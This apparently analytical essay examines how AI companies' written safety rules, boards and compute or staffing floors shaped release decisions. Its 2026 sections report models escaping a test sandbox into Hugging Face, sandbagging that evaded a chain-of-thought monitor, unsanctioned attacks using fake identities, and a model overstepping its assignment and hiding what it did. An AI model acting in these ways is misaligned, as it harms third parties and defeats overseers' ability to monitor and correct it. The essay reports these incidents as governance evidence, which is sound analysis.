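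OpenAI has disputed the overall account more than the individual events. Its chair, Bret Taylor, answered Toner in 2024 by citing a law firm's review, which had concluded that the old board did not dismiss Altman over product safety or the pace of development. That finding concerns the directors' motives and does not settle how many enhancements the DSB had approved. When Altman testified in May 2026, he defended OpenAI's for-profit structure as the only way to raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Musk's lawyers used statements by Murati, Toner and the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever to attack Altman's credibility.

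There are reasons for caution about this testimony. Toner had voted to dismiss Altman. Murati had a general complaint that Altman said opposite things to different people, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*. Musk owned a competitor and stood to gain from damage to OpenAI. Microsoft confirmed the India test, however, so that episode does not depend on their word. In the other two episodes, Toner could check a claim about approval because approvals left documents, and Murati could check hers because a particular lawyer was supposed to have given the advice. This matters for designing such rules, because an informal understanding that "safety has looked at it" would have been much harder to test.

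A DSB approval may not have meant much, because Toner's testimony suggests that the review Murati protected was itself rather rough. Toner said the committee's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to The Verge's trial coverage, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*. She also compared building AI models to alchemy, with no clear-cut way to test them for safety.

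### A week of tests for GPT-4o

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, added a requirement to test models before release. GPT-4o, launched on 13 May 2024, was an early trial of that requirement. In July 2024, the Sun Journal carried a report in which employees described pressure to finish the new tests by a launch date that leaders had already chosen. The team did the main testing in about a week. One employee complained that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe.

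OpenAI denied cutting corners. Its representative acknowledged that the schedule had been tight but said the team in charge of the tests had the full support of top executives. In April, executives had also agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would release an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already examined.

OpenAI seems to have kept its rule. Staff ran the tests and rated the model no higher than medium risk, which the framework allowed. The fallback also counts in OpenAI's favour, because it gave a bad result a practical consequence even though the date was fixed. But the framework set no minimum period for testing. A one-week review can only catch problems that appear within a week, and the reviewers know that a bad result would disappoint everybody.

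OpenAI created the SSC two weeks after GPT-4o came out, with Altman as a member, and in September 2024 made it an independent oversight committee without him. Its members included Adam D'Angelo, the only one of the four directors behind Altman's dismissal who was still on the board. Jay Peters of The Verge reported that company leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases. The promised briefings addressed the weakness that Toner had complained about, but directors still depended on managers for an accurate account.

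### Anthropic's precaution in May 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 and activated its ASL-3 protections the same day. It did so as a precaution, without having established that the model had crossed the threshold for chemical or biological weapons.

Under the Responsible Scaling Policy then in force, the decision belonged to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Before going ahead, they had to share it and the supporting reports with the board and the LTBT, but they didn't need either body's consent. Anthropic also published an account of the safeguards. Karnofsky later thought this account had made staff more careful about loosening them.

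The rule very probably changed how Anthropic released the model, which came with the particular protections Anthropic had committed to for a model of this kind. There is no sign that the rule changed the release date, since the protections and the model arrived together. Staff may have built the filters in the months before they were needed because of the threshold. Alternatively, Anthropic may have felt able to be cautious about the threshold because the filters were ready.

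Eight days before the release, Anthropic changed its policy to narrow the security standard that ASL-3 required. The standard no longer covered sophisticated theft by employees who already had access to systems that process a model's weights. Such theft is hard to prevent, and there is a reasonable case for excluding it at this level, but the timing meant that Anthropic met a standard it had just made easier. The board has to approve changes to the policy, so the directors had a stronger formal role in changing the standard than in deciding whether Anthropic had met it.

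### The Astra delay

OpenAI's 2026 decisions began with an accident in July, when OpenAI models taking a hacking test got out of their test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol. Fortune (2026) reported that an unnamed, unreleased model also played a key role and that OpenAI has since deactivated it. Astra, OpenAI's next large model, was not involved.

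Afterwards OpenAI paused some of its frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks while it isolated its training systems and expanded monitoring. Certain larger runs for future versions of Astra stayed on hold longer. OpenAI restarted a large run on 28 August under new safety requirements, and was still holding back some smaller experiments in September.

Separately, OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical capability threshold for cybersecurity, which covers models able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The next day it announced that it was pausing any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Automatic monitors would watch all of the model's work as an agent, including in training, and could trigger a security response to interrupt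 it. OpenAI also promised testing by government agencies and outside safety organisations.

OpenAI's slowdown of its Astra model followed a written rule. The company's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards for a Critical model during development as well as at release, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* described the slowdown as required by the framework. OpenAI voluntarily told the White House about it. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability.

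By 1 September OpenAI had firmer evidence. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark that asks models to turn known software flaws into working attacks. Some of those flaws might have appeared in its training data, so staff built a new test from twenty recent flaws. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test too, and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. OpenAI's experts also watched it break out of a hardened browser and take control of the host computer. The company classified Astra as Critical, its first model at that level.

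In the same announcement, OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient for release. Astra had refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with attacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Staff had also recreated the conditions of the Hugging Face incident with decoy targets. Sol, running without its production safeguards, targeted the decoys in 56% of tests, while Astra did so in none.

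OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, four weeks after the first warning. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations would get access first, and paying ChatGPT customers would follow within days. At first, only a small group of testers could use the model's most advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI had never announced an earlier launch date, so outsiders cannot tell how much of those four weeks was delay.

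#### What a reviewer would have had to weigh

Some evidence weighed against release. OpenAI relies partly on monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical report OpenAI published with the model, gives the results of tests in which staff told models to do badly on purpose and hide it. On a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, a monitor reading the models' reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate failures but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to catch such behaviour reliably if Astra tried it.

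This matters for approval because the case for release depended on tests of how Astra behaves. OpenAI had no evidence that Astra was underperforming without being told to, and most other alignment results had improved. A director with time and technical help might still have asked how far to trust those results, given that Astra can hide bad ones. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, did not have enough time to finish assessing whether Astra could escape monitoring while acting as an agent.

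Some of the doubts became clearer only after the launch. On 9 September OpenAI added to the system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. On 28 September the British institute reported that, in simulations, Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models, sometimes using fake identities to deceive software developers. The model often appeared to detect that it was in a simulation, which makes the result harder to interpret. The result casts some doubt on OpenAI's description of Astra as its most aligned model to date, but it does not prove that the release was a mistake.

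#### Who made the decision

It is not publicly clear who decided to release Astra. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group should have assessed the model and recommended a course of action, OpenAI Leadership should have decided, and the SSC should have overseen the process. But OpenAI's announcements of 7 August and 1 September do not name any of these bodies, and neither does its *Safety overview* (2026), which came out on launch day. All three use "we", as does the system card where it reports the Critical finding.

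Those public statements include a good deal about the model but very little about OpenAI's own procedure. They do not include what the advisory group recommended, whether Leadership followed the recommendation, or when the directors learned of the plan. The group may have done exactly what the framework asks, and the SSC may have questioned managers for days. Given the promise of briefings on major releases, it would be surprising if the committee had heard nothing. But without those details, readers cannot check whether OpenAI followed its own rules for making the decision.

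### The model OpenAI did not release

OpenAI planned to release an improved version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as quoted in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (CNA, 2026) noted that the news came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, where the company might have expected to present the model.

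Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the decision was made because the new version had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). One tested whether the model stayed within what users had authorised, and the other whether it reported truthfully what it had done. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model had used outside tools and services beyond its assignment without asking, and had tried to hide what it had or had not done. The concealment makes the overreach worse, because users cannot correct actions they don't know about.

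Here the outcome clearly changed, since OpenAI gave up the launch of a more capable model that was nearly ready. It is less clear which rule OpenAI was applying. The framework's thresholds are based on dangerous abilities, which do not include a tendency to deceive. But once a model reaches Critical, OpenAI's safeguards must also protect against harmful actions the model takes on its own. A successor to GPT-6 Astra would very likely also have been at that level, so the framework probably applied. Jain's reported explanation relied on the comparison with the previous model. OpenAI did not say how high the bar was, or whether it had set the bar before seeing the results.

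It is also unclear from these reports who made the decision. Jain announced the reasons but may not have made the choice. Christiano had joined the SSC nearly three weeks earlier, on 9 September, but there is no public evidence that he or the committee had any part in the cancellation. He joined too late to have influenced the release of GPT-6 Astra as a committee member.

### Anthropic's statements in August and November 2026

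While OpenAI was pausing some of its work, Anthropic argued that it did not need to pause its most capable models if people followed the safeguards in a 186-page report it had published. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* called this a reversal of roles, since Anthropic had usually been the more cautious of the two in public. Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during testing, after staff accidentally gave them internet access. Each company decided for itself whether to pause, based on its own incidents.

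Anthropic's next threshold decision appeared in an amended filing for its planned sale of shares, dated 10 November 2026. The company said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this "on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, not on anything it had observed in current models. Five days earlier, METR had published its own estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work.

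The policy allows the company to act on an expectation. If AI systems are about to speed up AI research, a company that waits until it has measured the change will start preparing late. But outsiders cannot easily check a company's forecast about its own future models, whether or not it predicts a speed-up.

The November finding did not automatically lead to a new release vote, because the threshold affects whether a Risk Report needs an outside review, not whether the board and the LTBT must approve it. It is unclear whether either body voted on the finding. Anthropic's promise to delay if it has a clear lead in models this powerful also became more relevant, though the company would judge for itself whether it had such a lead. The six-week delay Anthropic announced on 30 November was for protections against hacking, a different risk.

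The finding fits Karnofsky's account of why the old policy distorted judgement. The company was willing to say yes in November, when much less depended on the answer than before the February rewrite. That may well be a gain in honesty, but the admission was easier partly because the policy now constrained the company less.

### Did the rules constrain anyone in 2026?

One can read OpenAI's decisions as a success for written rules. The company had described the Critical level before it had a model anywhere near it. When a few days of tests suggested that Astra might qualify, the company paused non-compliant work almost at once, without waiting for proof. It could have found that Astra was still one level lower, since the evidence was preliminary, the framework leaves the final assessment to judgement, and nobody outside could have contradicted that finding.

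Delays also cost money, though the amount is hard to measure. A model earns nothing while it is delayed, and both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. After the GPT-6.1 Astra announcement, some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. A company that regarded its framework as publicity would have found reasons to avoid these costs.

OpenAI's leaders may also have decided to be careful for their own reasons and used the framework's terms to describe that decision. The two-week training pause followed the Hugging Face break-in, not the crossing of a threshold. Altman explained that OpenAI had always said it would act "if we felt" that capabilities were outrunning safety, which sounds more like leaders using their judgement than following a rule. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought that OpenAI was making a genuine effort, but also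 that more of its researchers would have left without a pause. OpenAI was also rewriting the framework during the same weeks it was applying it.

The two explanations predict different behaviour only when leaders want to release a model and the rule would stop or delay the release. No public account of 2026 describes such a conflict at OpenAI. The closest is Murati's dispute with Altman over GPT-4 Turbo, but that was three years earlier, under a different rule. There may have been other conflicts in private. The SSC's chair testified to delays, which suggests that directors and managers have not always agreed.

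The rules have a better claim to some credit for the August slowdown than for the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra. The category and its stated duties already existed, and OpenAI began to carry out those duties within a day of its finding. Leaders who were already worried by the Hugging Face break-in might have slowed down anyway, but the framework specified which model to worry about and what to do first. The cancellation looks more like a good decision by people who were free to decide otherwise. No published threshold required them to stop, and a small improvement on the two evaluations might have been enough for a launch.

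Toner, who had strongly criticized OpenAI's earlier processes, called the August pause a positive sign. In her view, pacing AI development means that developers give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, by choice or because they have to, rather than delaying for a fixed period. Whether a pause is voluntary may make no difference in a single case to the people a dangerous model could harm, but it matters for the next case, because a company with a different chief executive or a rival a week from launch may not choose to pause again.

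### Whether a company should hold the decision

In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, an article for the AI policy publication Transformer, Jackson (2026) accepted that OpenAI had chosen well and deserved a fair bit of credit, but objected to the choice being left to OpenAI. He called it "seemingly unilateral" and argued that it is negligent to rely on any private company to judge whether each new model is safe enough for the public.

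Part of Jackson's argument is about OpenAI, which had repeatedly failed to contain its models during internal work. When its agents got into Australian government medical data, the company seemingly took weeks to tell officials. The rest of his argument would apply to any developer. Companies make money by having the best model available, so each has a reason to approve a release, and one company's restraint gives its rivals a chance to get ahead. Jackson thought that Anthropic might want to exploit OpenAI's delay and that the companies further behind had huge incentives to push past safety concerns. He wanted regulation under which governments assess models and decide whether companies may release them.

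Board sign-off might make bad decisions rarer, but it would not answer the objection that the company decides unilaterally. If OpenAI's directors had voted on GPT-6.1 Astra, the decision would have been just as unilateral to people outside the company.

Jackson's alternative was not ready, however. In August the US government was still working out how to evaluate models before release, and companies that had seen an outline did not know how long a review would take or who would carry it out. A government reviewer would also face some of the same problems as a director. The British institute was expert and independent but still ran short of time to test Astra before launch. A legal power to refuse would help with the incentives but would not by itself provide the weeks needed for testing.

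Christiano started from a similar worry and joined the company's board. In his 9 September statement, he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three, but stressed that these were rough personal estimates. He feared that AI systems might soon take over AI research and improve very quickly. Developers also train their systems to collect as much reward as possible, which could teach the systems to undermine human control. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the danger to an acceptable level.

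He believed an acceptable level would take coordination within and between countries, so his view was closer to Jackson's than his new position might suggest. But he also thought developers could improve matters a lot on their own by strengthening their safeguards, slowing down where necessary and sharing evidence about risk. He joined OpenAI because he believed it could reduce the danger significantly if it rose to the occasion.

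Christiano wrote that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge all AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra partly meets that standard, since anyone can see that the model did not come out. The SSC's work does not meet it yet, because outsiders cannot see whether the committee questioned the release of GPT-6 Astra or simply heard about it.

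## Minimum safety staffing and investment

A release review can only use the evidence that staff had the time and equipment to gather. The team that tested GPT-4o in May 2024 had about a week. Williams and Freund also suggested a minimum level of staffing or investment for Anthropic's published safety goals, which would apply to the work of gathering evidence before a review. A staffing floor is a minimum number or share of employees assigned to safety. An investment floor is a minimum amount or share of money or computing power ("compute") reserved for safety.

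In July 2023, OpenAI promised that research on controlling future AI systems would get a fifth of the compute the company then had. Less than a year later, it dissolved the team it had set up to lead that research. The wording of the promise allowed much of what went wrong.

### What a floor has to specify

A promise to spend 10% on safety is vague until the company settles the details, including whether the 10% refers to people, money or compute. Any of these measures can be misleading on its own. A company can hire fifty safety researchers and give them too few chips to run an experiment. Money covers both salaries and chips, but a company that owns its chips sets the price it charges its own researchers for them, so it can inflate its safety spending.

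A percentage commitment also needs to specify the total and the period it applies to. A tenth of each year's compute rises as the company grows, whereas a tenth of this year's compute stays fixed and becomes less significant. If the percentage is a yearly average, a company could under-resource a team until November and make up the difference in December, after releasing that year's models.

People disagree most about what counts as safety work. Research on whether a future model might deceive its developers would count under almost any definition, but filters against misuse, protection of model weights from theft, and legal compliance might not. Someone therefore has to certify the share of compute that goes to safety, and the certification provides little assurance if the head of research both allocates the compute and certifies the share.

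Finally, a breach needs a consequence. The company might have to report a shortfall to its board and correct it within a set time, or delay its next large training run until it meets the minimum. Without a rule like this, a team that gets less than the minimum can only complain or resign.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team on 5 July 2023 to work on making superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, follow human intentions when people can no longer reliably check its work. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team, which aimed to solve the core technical problems in four years. OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). Leike wrote that this was "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches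 Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

OpenAI's promise specified a share of the compute it had secured and a period for delivering it. It also partly defined the work by describing the new team's research as additional to what OpenAI was already doing to make current models like ChatGPT safer. But OpenAI did not disclose how much compute it had secured, or whether that included chips it had ordered but not yet received. It named nobody to certify the share and set no consequence for missing it. It also promised the compute to the problem and not strictly to the team, since it expected many other teams to contribute.

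Press reports made the promise sound larger. The South China Morning Post wrote that OpenAI was dedicating 20% of the computing power "it has secured over the next four years". This omits the words "to date", so it reads like 20% of all the computing power OpenAI would acquire by 2027.

In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left within days of each other. OpenAI told the rest of the team, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the group and moving them elsewhere in the company. Kahn (2024) then reported in a Fortune investigation, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that according to half a dozen sources the team had never received anything close to 20%. Its compute came from the ordinary company budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. The team could request extra "flex" compute between reviews, but senior managers routinely refused. One source said that OpenAI had never set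 clear metrics for calculating the 20%.

Kahn's sources disagreed about when the compute shortage started. Five said it worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman and then stopped taking part in the team's work. Another said the team had been short from the beginning. They agreed that without Sutskever the team had nobody with enough influence to win arguments over compute, so in practice its share depended on one executive's standing. The team still published research, including experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but a source said the shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas.

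These sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. But Leike had already written under his own name that the team was sometimes "struggling for compute".

OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied publicly to Leike, thanking him and writing that the company needed to keep strengthening its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They emphasized testing models under development much more than theories about controlling later ones.

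That summer a group of US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the pledge. Altman then wrote on X that the company was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company". This was broader than the 2023 pledge, which set aside compute for aligning superintelligence, on top of safety work on existing products. Under Altman's wording, the tests and filters for ChatGPT could also count. OpenAI may have met the target on that definition, but it did not publish figures that would let anyone check.

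It is hard to show that OpenAI broke its original promise. The reporting is good evidence that managers did not treat the 20% as a binding budget commitment. But the four-year period runs until July 2027, and OpenAI could argue that it had planned to spend most of the compute late, or that other teams' work counted. Quarterly minimums and a list of eligible projects would have settled the question by the end of 2023.

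### What growth does to a fixed amount

Suppose a company has 100 units of compute when it makes the pledge, and then uses 100, 300, 900 and 2,700 units over the next four years. If it pledged 20% of what it had at the start, it must give safety research 20 units in total. The table compares spreading those 20 units evenly over the four years with setting a minimum of 20% of each year's use.

| Year | Compute used | Fixed pledge, spread evenly | Share of that year's use | 20% of actual use |
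|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5 | 5% | 20 |
| 2 | 300 | 5 | 1.7% | 60 |
| 3 | 900 | 5 | 0.6% | 180 |
| 4 | 2,700 | 5 | 0.2% | 540 |
| Total | 4,000 | 20 | 0.5% | 800 |

The fixed pledge comes to 0.5% of the 4,000 units used, and the floor based on actual use is forty times larger. Compute can also mean a stock of chips. On that third reading, reserving a fifth of the original chips for four years would give the researchers 20 units a year, or 80 units in all, which is 2% of the total. Kahn's source described the same confusion inside OpenAI, where nobody had told the team whether to expect 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1% or 2% at first and most of the rest in the fourth year.

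Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year, so threefold yearly growth is not an extreme assumption. If use in the example grew fourfold a year, the total would be 8,500 units and the fixed pledge would equal about 0.24% of it.

A floor set as a percentage of current compute use avoids this shrinkage but can become very expensive. In the fourth year it would reserve 540 units, more than five times everything the company owned when it made the promise, and a team of 25 might have no sensible use for that much. Much of an AI company's compute also goes to answering customers, so the floor would rise whenever a product became popular. A share of the compute used for research and training would work better, but it would still be a real sacrifice rather than the cheap addition that Williams and Freund suggested.

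### Staff who left

OpenAI's safety teams lost people as well as compute. Kahn counted at least six safety researchers who left in the months before May 2024, besides Sutskever and Leike. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, said he had lost trust in the leadership's ability to handle artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. In August 2024 he told Fortune that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety at OpenAI remained. Miles Brundage, who advised the company on its readiness for AGI, left that October, and OpenAI dissolved his team too.

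In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, and Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned in the same week. Intelligibberish's *The People Paid to Keep AI Safe Are Quitting in Droves* (2026) treats their resignations as part of one exodus, but their reasons differed. Sharma wrote that the world was in peril from several connected crises, including AI and bioweapons, while Hitzig objected mainly to advertising in ChatGPT. Without turnover rates for other employees, a list of resignations cannot show that safety researchers leave unusually often.

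A staffing minimum would have obliged OpenAI to replace the people it lost, which might have helped after half a team had left. It would not have replaced Sutskever's influence. If the minimum had counted employees by their background, the count would not have changed when OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team and moved its researchers to other groups.

### How many people work on safety

Estimates of safety headcount differ so much that a company could meet or miss the same staffing minimum depending on who counts. Olson (2026) gave what she called a rough estimate in a March newspaper column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. According to Mentat's summary of the column, she put the total at about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at four AI companies, or 3.4%, with about 200 at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. The xAI figure, at least, is consistent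 with the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* gives a far lower number for OpenAI. It estimates that 604 people worked full-time on technical AI safety across all organisations, including 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. The estimates for the companies relied partly on their research agendas and published work. These estimates covered teams that worked full-time on advancing technical safety, so they could miss many people who spend part of their time on it.

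Olson's figure for OpenAI is about thirteen times as high. Hiring between the two counts may explain some of the gap, but most of it probably comes from different definitions of safety staff. OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March 2026, so its safety staff made up either 4.4% or 0.3% of the company, depending on the count. Managers who had to meet a 4% minimum would have a reason to prefer the broader definition.

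Tetley (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI also planned to grow, to about 8,000 people by the end of the year. If the 200 safety staff stayed and OpenAI hired no more safety staff, their share would fall to 2.5%. Keeping it at 4.4% would take about 156 more safety staff. A minimum set as a fixed headcount would allow this decline, while one set as a percentage of all staff would require safety hiring to keep pace with the rest of the company.

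Outsiders know even less about spending. In April 2025 CBS News asked leading AI companies what share of their compute went to safety research, and none gave a number. The Future of Life Institute grades nine companies on 37 indicators, but none covers safety headcount or safety's share of the budget. A company could begin by publishing the percentage of its compute that goes to safety research and what it counts as safety research. This would not reveal how much compute it has, which it may have good commercial reasons to keep secret.

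### Proposals for much higher floors

Some prominent scientists have asked for a much larger share. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton, Yao and colleagues, 2024) called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. The paper noted that only an estimated 1% to 3% of AI publications were about safety, and it listed research problems to fund, such as making models honest and detecting dangerous abilities. Chinese and Western scientists who met at Ditchley Park in England in October 2023 had asked developers for the same fraction in a joint statement. In a 2025 CBS interview, Hinton suggested that about a third of computing power should go to safety.

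The one-third figure is more a statement of priority than a calculation. The scientists did not work out what the listed research would cost or show that a quarter would be too little. If half of the 11,000 employees worked in research and development, a third of those would be about 1,830 people, nearly five times the 373 Olson counted. Companies could hardly recruit that many experienced safety researchers quickly from a field that had about 600 in 2025.

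Anthropic once had a much smaller minimum. Its first safety policy, from 2023, included using 1% of compute for elicitation, which means trying to bring out a model's full abilities during tests so that testers don't miss dangerous ones. Anthropic dropped the figure in October 2024 because it had found that specific methods could become outdated. Testers now have to match the effort they would expect from a potential attacker. This standard is closer to what matters, but it is harder to audit because it requires a judgment about attackers, while the 1% could have been checked from computer logs.

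### Anthropic's Roadmap and how a floor could attach to it

Anthropic's policy now leaves the amount of safety staffing and investment to judgement. The Responsible Scaling Officer oversees "the allocation of sufficient resources", wording similar to the duty in the European Union's code of practice. Anthropic publishes its specific plans in the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals in security, safeguards against misuse, alignment and policy. It describes these as "not hard commitments but rather public goals" and grades its own progress. Mowshowitz complained that the commitments were so loose, and the goals even looser, that people needed new words for them.

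Anthropic intends the Roadmap to influence how it uses its staff. Many of the goals require several departments to work together, sometimes against immediate commercial priorities, and Anthropic hopes that a public target will get them to do so. All full-time employees, the board and the LTBT receive the unredacted version. Risk Reports must discuss changes to the Roadmap and any goals the company missed.

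On 19 October 2026 the list had five dated goals. By January 2027 Anthropic aims to have automated its investigations of some cyberattacks, and to keep central records of all its critical AI development and have AI systems search those records for signs of sabotage or theft. By July 2027 it aims to complete a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements. The other two goals are policy proposals. None of the public goals includes a headcount, a budget or a share of compute, though the redacted parts may be more specific.

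The record so far is mixed. Anthropic's archive, *Previous goals*, makes it unusually easy to follow because it keeps the original wording and dates. The company met one goal almost three months early. The goal was to develop an internal method for finding ways around its biological weapons filters that was at least as good as all the outside participants in its bug bounties, which pay people to find such weaknesses. The automated system it built matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 comparisons, and took 24 to 48 hours, compared with weeks or months for the bounties.

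Anthropic delayed another goal because it moved the resources to other work. In May 2026 it postponed the first phase of an experimental security project from 15 May to 30 September to speed up the broader list of security improvements, which it judged would do more for safety. In October it reported that it had broadly achieved the substance of the project but had not focused on physical security, again in favour of other work.

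The alignment goal is the more worrying case. It was due on 1 October 2026, but on 19 October Anthropic retired it, with no dated replacement, while it considered which alignment goals would be most effective. The company had done much of what it planned, but had tested its own alignment arguments less extensively than intended. It had also stopped routinely checking a sample of its training data for conflicts with Claude's constitution, which describes how the model should behave, because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed.

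These cases are a useful test of the GovAI suggestion. If every goal had its own staffing floor, the May decision would have breached one, even if Anthropic was right that the decision improved safety. The floor for the alignment goal would have lapsed when Anthropic retired the goal. A rule that kept people checking training data after the check stopped finding anything would have wasted their time.

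A minimum would work better if it covered the Roadmap's areas as a whole. To use purely illustrative figures, Anthropic could reserve 10% of its research staff and research compute for the Roadmap, with at least 2% each for security, safeguards and alignment, and move the remaining 4% freely among the Roadmap's areas. Managers could still shift reserved staff between security projects, but not to a new product. The separate minimums would stop the company from filling the whole quota with policy staff.

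Most of the reporting channels already exist. The finance department could send the quarterly percentages to the board and the LTBT, and Anthropic could publish them in the next Risk Report with an explanation of any shortfall. If Anthropic set the minimums at about its present levels, the promise would require little change at first. It would mainly protect safety teams later, when a competitor is close behind and a product team wants the chips they use. OpenAI's researchers lost that kind of dispute over the quarterly budget.

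### What happened when hospitals had to meet a minimum

Nurse staffing laws provide much better evidence about minimums than AI companies do. They usually limit the number of patients per nurse on a ward on each shift. With a limit of four, a ward with 28 patients needs seven nurses, and it needs nine if eight more patients arrive.

In 1999 California passed the first US law setting minimum nurse staffing in hospitals, and it applied the limits from 2004. General medical and surgical wards could have at most six patients per nurse at first, and five from 2005. *Implications of the California Nurse Staffing Mandate for Other States* (Aiken, Sloane, Cimiotti and colleagues, 2010) used a survey of 22,336 nurses in California, New Jersey and Pennsylvania. Nurses on California's medical and surgical wards had about two fewer patients each than those in the other two states. The paper estimated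 that with California's ratios, New Jersey would have had 13.9% fewer deaths among surgical patients and Pennsylvania 10.6% fewer. But it compared different states at one point in time, and hospitals with more nurses may also be better in other ways.

Studies that followed hospitals through the change found less benefit to patients. *The effect of a hospital nurse staffing mandate on patient health outcomes* (Cook, Gaynor, Stephens and colleagues, 2012) compared Californian hospitals that had to hire nurses with those that already met the standard. The law improved staffing where it had been low, but patient safety there did not improve relative to the other hospitals on the measures used. *California's Minimum Nurse Staffing Legislation* (Mark, Harless, Spetz and colleagues, 2013) compared Californian hospitals with hospitals in twelve other states. Staffing rose more in California, and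 the results for patients were mixed. In some groups of hospitals, fewer patients died of treatable complications, but infections from medical care increased.

Results from Queensland, Australia, are more encouraging. In July 2016 the state limited 27 public hospitals to an average of four patients per nurse during the day and seven at night on medical and surgical wards. *Effects of nurse-to-patient ratio legislation* (McHugh, Aiken, Sloane and colleagues, 2021), published in the Lancet, compared these hospitals with 28 that the rule did not cover, using the records of more than 230,000 patients from before the change and more than 250,000 from two years after it.

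The odds that a patient would die within 30 days of admission fell by 11% in the hospitals with the new limits and rose by 7% in the comparison hospitals, though that rise could be due to chance. Only 36 of the hospitals had reliable staffing data. The number of these with more than 4.5 patients per nurse fell from 30 to 21, mostly because of changes in the hospitals under the rule. Where each nurse had one fewer patient, the odds of death fell by about 7%. This link makes it more likely that better staffing caused the drop in deaths.

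McHugh and colleagues estimated that the policy had prevented 145 deaths. The 167 extra nurses cost about 33 million Australian dollars over two years, while shorter stays and fewer readmissions saved about 69 million. By contrast, *Minimum nurse staffing legislation and the financial performance of California hospitals* (Reiter, Harless, Pink and colleagues, 2012) found that California's law had put some hospitals under substantial financial pressure.

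Queensland did not choose its 27 hospitals at random, so other differences between these and the comparison hospitals may have affected the results. Aiken, Sloane and McHugh are also in the same research group, while other researchers produced the less favourable Californian findings. Together, the studies are good evidence that an enforced minimum raises staffing, and weaker evidence that it can save lives.

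### What carries over to AI companies

Minimum staffing is harder to check for AI safety researchers than for nurses. Nurses are licensed and work on particular wards, so an inspector can confirm they are present and compare the roster with the number of patients. Safety researchers have no licence, and someone can spend a year on a safety team without producing anything useful, or solve an important problem while working on a product. Hospitals also learn quickly whether care has improved, because patient deaths are common enough for researchers to measure a change of a few percent, which is impossible for AI catastrophes that have not happened.

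Some safety work is more like nursing than research, because minimum staffing can be tied to workload, much as a hospital's can be tied to its number of patients. For example, AI companies employ people to review suspicious activity that automatic monitors have flagged. If the monitors flag 2,000 conversations a day and one person can review 50 properly, the company needs 40 reviewers. If the number of flags triples, it needs 120. An auditor could check the backlog to see whether it has enough.

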